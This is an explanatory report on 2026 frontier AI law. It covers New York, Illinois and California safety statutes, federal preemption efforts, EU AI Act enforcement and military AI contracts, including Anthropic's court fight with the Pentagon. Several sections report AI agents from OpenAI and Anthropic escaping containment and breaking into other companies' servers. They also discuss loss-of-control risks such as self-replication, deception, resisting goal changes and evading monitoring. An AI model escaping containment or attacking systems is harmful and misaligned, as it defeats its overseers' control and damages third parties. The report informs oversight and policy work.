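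The amended Act is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write rules, including ones that require more reporting. But the final Act has no whistleblower protection and requires no audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

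A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the new office and paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the Act does not allow the office to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The required contents are company names, addresses, major owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could treat as a minor expense.

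### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring outside audits of developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law has the same thresholds as California's and the same penalties as New York's. The framework and audit requirements take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the Act.

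The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Companies that signed the Accord, by contrast, promised an outside audit voluntarily and can keep the results private.

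The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, which largely means whether the developer followed its own rules. If a framework allowed the release of a model that could disable a power grid, the developer could release that model and still pass. The audit is most likely to help where a company's practice differs from its published policy. For example, an auditor who had read OpenAI's incident records in June 2026 might have asked why staff let the hacking tests continue. But an annual audit could easily have come too late.

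California has begun regulating AI auditors but does not require developers to have audits. Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, saying that AI's potential consequences "demand sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). SB 813 creates a voluntary system, run by the state's Government Operations Agency, for organisations that independently assess AI models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it the first such law in the country. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These laws could help developers find a competent auditor before the Illinois deadline.

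| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 calculations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Framework, model reports, whistleblower protection | Framework, model reports, disclosure statement | Framework, model reports, disclosure statement, whistleblower protection, yearly audit |
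| Incident deadline (24 hours if life is in imminent danger) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | Attorney general; emergency management agency for disclosure statements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
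| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | None | None | None |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

### Preemption without a statute

The US Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state ones, so Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws. A president's policy does not have that force. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, Trump therefore tries to weaken state laws by other means, mainly lawsuits, conditions on federal money and the powers of federal agencies.

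The order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging state AI laws in court. The Justice Department has since merged that task force into its Super Intelligence Task Force. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and make the states that had them ineligible for money from a federal broadband programme, except money for building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants, which could include a binding promise from a state not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

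The order also required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FTC had to explain when federal law against deception preempts state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs".

The FTC's theory has little bearing on SB 53 and its successors, which don't tell developers what their models should say. An FCC standard would threaten these laws more directly, because they mostly require reporting and disclosure. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications, and it is doubtful that this power covers how a company tests its models. Developers could also argue that forcing them to publish risk assessments violates the First Amendment, much as manufacturers argued against having to make disclosures about conflict minerals. Courts are more willing to uphold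 requirements to disclose plain facts, and a state would argue that a framework only describes the company's own procedures.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In it, the FTC argues that federal law implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. A federal regulation can override state law if Congress authorized the agency to issue it, but a policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law. The FTC had not finalized the proposal by late November.

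#### What happened in Colorado

Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating against people in important decisions, such as hiring. The act was not aimed at frontier models. Executive Order 14365 criticised it by name, claiming that it might force models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued.

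No court ruled on either suit before Colorado rewrote the law. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The change gave the administration much of what it wanted, though the suits were probably not the only reason for it, since Colorado had already postponed the original law. But legislators elsewhere now know that a strict AI law may bring an expensive fight with the federal government.

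#### Can only Congress preempt?

Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban states from regulating AI. He is right that an executive order can't do either. But the Justice Department doesn't need a new statute to ask a court to strike down a state law that violates the Constitution.

One of the order's arguments is that some state AI laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs born to sows in cramped pens, even though almost all the affected farms were in other states. The three frontier laws are also easier to defend because they treat local and out-of-state developers alike. New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

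The funding condition also has a legal weakness, because Congress controls federal spending and an agency needs its authority to add conditions that the original statute did not contain. The order reflects this limit by applying the broadband condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". A state might still comply rather than wait years for a court to decide whether it was entitled to the money.

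Congress could settle the matter, and one bill before it, the FRONTIER Act, would displace some state duties on developers by statute.

### Fifty sets of rules or one template?

The three state frontier laws share most of their definitions and duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they have effectively become a national standard. A developer can write one framework for all three states and meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere. A start-up does not have to write a framework until its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The administration's complaint that 50 different sets of rules would burden start-ups most therefore describes these laws poorly.

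The objection may become stronger. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's thresholds. Another state could also pass the ban that New York dropped. Companies can fairly object that, because developers do not usually train a separate frontier model for each state, one legislature might in practice decide what people in the other 49 could use.

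Federal officials also have information about models that state officials lack. The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 measure how good models are at cyberattacks, while California's emergency office mostly has to rely on what developers tell it. A federal regulator with access to the test results could better judge which models are dangerous. That is a reason to create a federal standard, but removing the state laws first would leave developers subject to neither.

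The state laws already allow a federal standard to replace their own requirements, at least for incident reports. California and New York can let developers follow a federal standard that is equivalent or stricter, and Illinois will do so if the standard also requires equivalent audits. The federal standard could be a guidance document with no penalties of its own, but a developer that chose to follow it and then failed to do so would be breaking state law.

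## What does the EU AI Act forbid, and what does it require of frontier models?

The European Union's AI Act bans ten practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, but it does not ban building a superintelligence. It also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order a model off the European market. By early December the Commission had questioned about 30 companies but had not announced a fine or restriction against any of them.

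### From 2050 to next year

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in Paris in February 2025 that some people expected AI models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). Three months later, she presented this as the Commission's own forecast. In a budget conference speech published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she said the EU had negotiated its current budget in the belief that AI would reach that point around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* called the statement remarkable for the EU's highest official.

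Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget, since the EU commits 90% of the current one in advance. Her forecast wasn't about superintelligence, and it is hard to judge whether it came true in 2026 because she gave no test for human reasoning in a machine.

By September 2026, von der Leyen was more worried about AI systems that help build better versions of themselves. In her State of the Union speech, she said that the dangers of these self-improving models were "becoming ever more apparent", according to Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026). The heads of the most advanced companies had told the EU that it was time to slow down on them, and she promised to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. She proposed no new limit. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that the steps she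 announced against AI-powered hacking were partnerships and a meeting.

In the same speech, von der Leyen said that Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Europe would also lose less than the United States or China if frontier development slowed, because few frontier developers are European.

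In August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the most serious security threat from AI was people losing control of it, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkması ciddi güvenlik riski oluşturuyor*. In Dublin on 14 October she said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports.

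She also suggested that some companies' warnings about their own products might be marketing. But cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her, in German, as saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The AI Act does not contain a simple rule to that effect.

### Ten banned practices

Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI and the sale of systems for those uses. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the banned uses as manipulation, exploitation, and social control or surveillance. The first eight bans below have applied since 2 February 2025, and the last two since 2 December 2026.

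- manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly without good reason
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
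- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer things like race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with some exceptions
- generating sexually explicit images of real people without their consent
- generating child sexual abuse material

A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Enforcement And Transparency Obligations Under The EU AI Act*.

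A developer could train a system that outperformed every human scientist without doing anything on this list. Using that system to trick pensioners out of their savings would break the law, but so would using a much weaker chatbot to do the same. The list also does not include losing control of a system. If a system copied itself to a stranger's server and did not shut down when instructed to, that alone would not breach Article 5.

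The list reflects how the Commission first designed the law. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) explains that the April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, proposing strict rules for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because a single model can do both tasks and thousands of others. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a jet engine that manufacturers can build into civilian or military aircraft. In December 2023, the EU's negotiators agreed to add separate rules for the models themselves.

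### What a frontier developer must do

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give businesses that build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Articles 51 to 55 add duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or calculations. This is a tenth of the threshold in South Korea and the three US states. The imaginary cluster of 25,000 chips that would take 46 days to reach the South Korean threshold would pass the European one in less than five days. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so it can cover start-ups too.

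A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, based on factors such as its abilities, its autonomy and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. The duties for systemic risk still apply if the model is released as open source.

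Article 55 states those duties in a few lines. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out steps for meeting them. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in the drafting.

| Duty under Article 55 | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses | Tests of dangerous abilities and tendencies, usually with independent outside evaluators |
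| Assess and reduce systemic risks | A written framework with limits on acceptable risk, set in advance, and a report on each model |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | A first report within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | Security against theft by outsiders and by the company's own staff |

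The Code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to the Code, possible causes of loss of control include deception, self-replication, self-improvement and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

Suppose a developer is training a model that might be able to copy itself to a rented server. Under the Code, the developer would first describe how this could happen and what harm might follow. The developer would then test whether the model could do it and whether it tended to try, and decide whether the risk remaining after safeguards was within the limit the developer had set. If the risk was too high, the developer would have to reduce it before going ahead, and might have to delay, restrict or withdraw the model.

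The developer still chooses the limit, as it does under California's SB 53. But European officials receive the framework and the model report, and they can tell a developer that its limit is too lax. None of the three US state frontier laws lets officials take a model off the market because they disagree with the developer's judgement.

#### What signing the Code changes

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

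All of these companies have the same duties under the Act, whether or not they signed the Code. A signatory can show compliance by following the Code, which the Commission has already accepted as adequate, while Meta, which did not sign, has to show that its own methods are adequate. Signing does not prove that a company complies, and breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. But a signatory that released a model above its own risk limit would give the Commission good evidence that it had breached Article 55. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

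The Code recommends, for example, staged access, in which a developer gives vetted users access to a model before releasing it to the public. Mondaq's article on large models describes Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners as an example of this. Anthropic probably made that decision for its own reasons, but the Code gives it another reason not to reverse it quietly.

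### A fine of €1.2 billion

The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can now take several steps against a developer.

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an interface or by accessing its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the start of these powers as the end of the grace period. A panel of 60 independent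 scientists supports the office and can alert it to a systemic risk. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the calculation is:

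0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The maximum is €1.2 billion, because this is far above €15 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. By comparison, New York's law allows a penalty of $3 million for a repeated violation.

The Commission can fine a developer that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", so it does not have to prove intent, which is the main obstacle to a criminal hacking case in the United States. A developer that assessed the risk carelessly could be fined. The fine must be proportionate to the seriousness and length of the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

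An order to withdraw a model applies only in the EU, but few companies would want to lose a market of about 450 million people. Customers elsewhere would also ask why the EU had banned the product.

### Questions, but no decision

The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before disclosing them publicly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU.

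The European Commission sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20. Virkkunen gave these figures in October and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

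The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the two companies as under investigation. They had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

In November it asked for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which bears directly on loss of control because a developer that can't tell what its agents are doing has little chance of stopping them in time.

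In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any finding of a breach, order to restrict a model or fine.

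### Research, in-house models and the military

Whether the Commission could win a case against OpenAI depends partly on Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Constantin cites lawyers who say this exemption puts the laboratory incidents outside the Act. The Council of Europe's convention has a similar exemption.

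The exemption covers work done before a model goes on the market, so it applies more clearly to OpenAI's research prototype, which was never meant for release, than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. Developers must keep managing the systemic risks of a model they already sell, and Article 55 includes risks from its development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

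The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act uses to mean tests that a company runs outside the laboratory to collect data. The agents did reach the real world when they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI didn't plan for them to be there, so a court might hesitate to count their escape as such a test.

OpenAI would have another defence against a fine. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. EU law generally bars punishing someone more severely than the law allowed at the time of the offence. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued after 2 August, such as poor containment that the company had not fixed.

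The same uncertainty affects incident reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not be reportable. For example, if the unreleased prototype had been the only model to attack, OpenAI could have argued that the reporting duty did not apply. A regulator would then have to learn about the most dangerous experimental models from the press or the victims. In California, OpenAI may not have had to report even the attack that happened.

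#### Models that a company keeps for itself

If a developer never sells its most capable model and uses it only to design the next one, the Act's duties might not apply to that model. Recital 97, part of an introduction that helps courts interpret the Act, says the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes. This exception holds only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and the model does not affect people's rights.

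Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. An unreleased model that checks every message to a public chatbot is clearly part of a service. It is less clear whether a model that writes most of the code for a company's next product is essential to that product. The company could say that its engineers would have built the product without the model, but more slowly. Until this is settled, recursive self-improvement could go quite far inside a company before the AI Office is sure it has the right to look into it.

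The Act also does little to constrain a company that stays out of the EU market. It covers foreign developers that place models on that market, so being American doesn't exempt OpenAI. But a laboratory in Nevada that never offered its model in the EU would not have to follow Articles 51 to 55, even if the model later escaped and attacked a hospital in Lyon.

#### Military and national security use

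The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a developer sells one model to hospitals and to an army, the army's targeting system is exempt, but the developer must still test the model and reduce its systemic risks because it also sells the model to civilians. A model built only for an intelligence agency would very probably be exempt, however capable it was.

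### Objections from industry and from safety groups

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does add detail to the Act, since signatories accept outside evaluators and a five-day deadline, neither of which Article 55 mentions. But the Code is voluntary. Meta could still propose a better alternative, and it has to satisfy Article 55 either way.

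Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* that developers also complain about the cost of evaluations and the risk to their trade secrets. Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies, which spend far more on training a model than on testing it. It is a stronger objection for start-ups, because the Act sets no minimum revenue and strong models passed its threshold of 10^25 calculations years ago. As training runs grow, that threshold will cover more models that are far from the frontier, though the Commission can raise it without a new law.

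The Trump administration's objection is political. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could become part of a trade dispute, which gives the Commission a reason to move slowly that is unrelated to the evidence.

Safety groups fear that the Commission will move too slowly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that wrote to the Commission before enforcement began, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years". She wanted officials to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Four months later, the Commission had focused on those companies but was still reading their answers.

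In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter, summarised in Uuk's newsletter and supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups want the Commission to be ready to move from asking questions to running evaluations, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own reports. A developer counts its own computation, so a false count could keep a model out of the systemic-risk category. It also runs many of its own tests and reports the results. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check such claims.

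That criticism seems more important than the complaint about speed. The Commission can evaluate a model, but it needs people and computing power to do it well, and Virkkunen herself says evaluation is getting harder because the models have become so advanced. The AI Office has strong legal powers but has not yet shown publicly that it can find a danger a developer has missed. Britain's AI Security Institute has experience with evaluations, but no legal powers.

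### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU was amending the Act to make it easier for businesses to follow while safety groups were asking for stricter enforcement. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's new powers began.

The Omnibus mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which companies use for purposes such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Omnibus also added the two bans on sexual images and gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising products that a company builds on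 its own model.

The Omnibus did not roll back any duty that was already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The threshold, systemic-risk duties and maximum fines for frontier developers therefore stayed the same. The Omnibus also did not close the gaps for research or in-house models, or add superintelligence to the banned practices. A bank that uses AI to score loan applications has another 16 months to prepare for its new duties, but the developer of the underlying frontier model must already manage the risk of losing control of it.

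## Do government and military AI programmes carry legal limits of their own?

The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, and American government programmes carry few limits of their own. The executive order behind the main civilian programme protects secrets and data but does not restrict the capabilities of the resulting AI. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has a policy on autonomous weapons, but its own leaders can change it. In 2026 the department demanded that AI suppliers drop their limits on how it could use their models, and it excluded Anthropic for keeping two of them.

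### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy has to connect the supercomputers of its national laboratories to the government's scientific data. Researchers will use this platform to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department also had to review which laboratories could run robotic experiments directed by AI. It had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform.

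Most of the order's conditions protect the platform from outsiders. The energy secretary must follow the rules on classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains, and must set up strict vetting of the platform's users. Outside partners must meet privacy and export-control requirements. These conditions might stop a spy from copying a model that can design dangerous viruses, but they do not require anyone to check whether a model has that ability. They also set no computation threshold like California's.

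The order otherwise relies on general law. Agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and outsiders cannot sue to enforce it. Applicable law includes the Atomic Energy Act, which strictly limits who may see data on nuclear weapons, so it would also limit who could use a model trained on that data. But states generally can't regulate the federal government's own activities, so California's SB 53 would not apply to a frontier model that the department trained itself.

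If one of the platform's agents damaged a hospital's network, the hospital could try to sue the United States for negligence by federal employees. The Federal Tort Claims Act bars such claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, and a decision about how much to test an experimental agent might well count. The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits because Congress did not pass a statute on atomic energy until 1946, a year after the United States used the bomb.

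### Human judgment over the use of force

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. Suppose a commander sends a drone over a battlefield for an hour with instructions to destroy any enemy tank it finds. The commander may have exercised enough judgement by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The department decides what level of judgement is appropriate for each weapon and situation.

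Senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before the military uses them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive without congressional approval, although a 2023 statute requires it to notify the defence committees of a change within 30 days.

The law of war is firmer because the department cannot waive it. It prohibits attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It regulates how armed forces attack, but does not ban autonomous weapons as such.

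#### Nuclear weapons

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and Congress has set no penalty for letting AI take part in carrying out the order. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying funds for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

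President Biden and President Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment with no means of inspection. It also did not cover the information that leaders rely on to make that decision. If an AI early-warning system wrongly reported hundreds of incoming missiles, a president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch, even though the decision would formally remain in human hands.

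#### A committee on advanced AI

The defence authorisation act for 2026 also requires a Pentagon steering committee to study how AI may develop, including towards AGI, and how the department should adopt and oversee it. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The act is one of the few American statutes that mention AGI, but it gives the committee no power to stop a project.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

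American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship with Anthropic broke down.

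Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

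Such a clause stops a supplier from adding its own limits to those in the law. Lawful use is very broad for a military. It includes killing enemy soldiers, and the federal hacking law does not prohibit lawfully authorised intelligence work. An AI agent that broke into a foreign ministry's server for the National Security Agency might therefore comply with the clause.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

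Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

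Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Formal designations under two statutes followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memorandum, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

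The military could not stop using Claude immediately. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### One win and one loss in court

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Judge Lin in San Francisco ruled largely for the company on 27 August. The statute in her case, 10 U.S.C. 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms.

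Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had wrongly denied the company a chance to respond before punishing it. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. But Lin said the department could choose its suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 on 25 September that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority decided Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the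 definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

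By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after the Pentagon installed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. Other AI suppliers also train their models and could in theory update them, and most train them to refuse some requests. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

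Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Anthropic also thinks Claude can behave unexpectedly, and gives that as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. The government conceded in Lin's case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so unpredictability alone can't explain why the department excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors.

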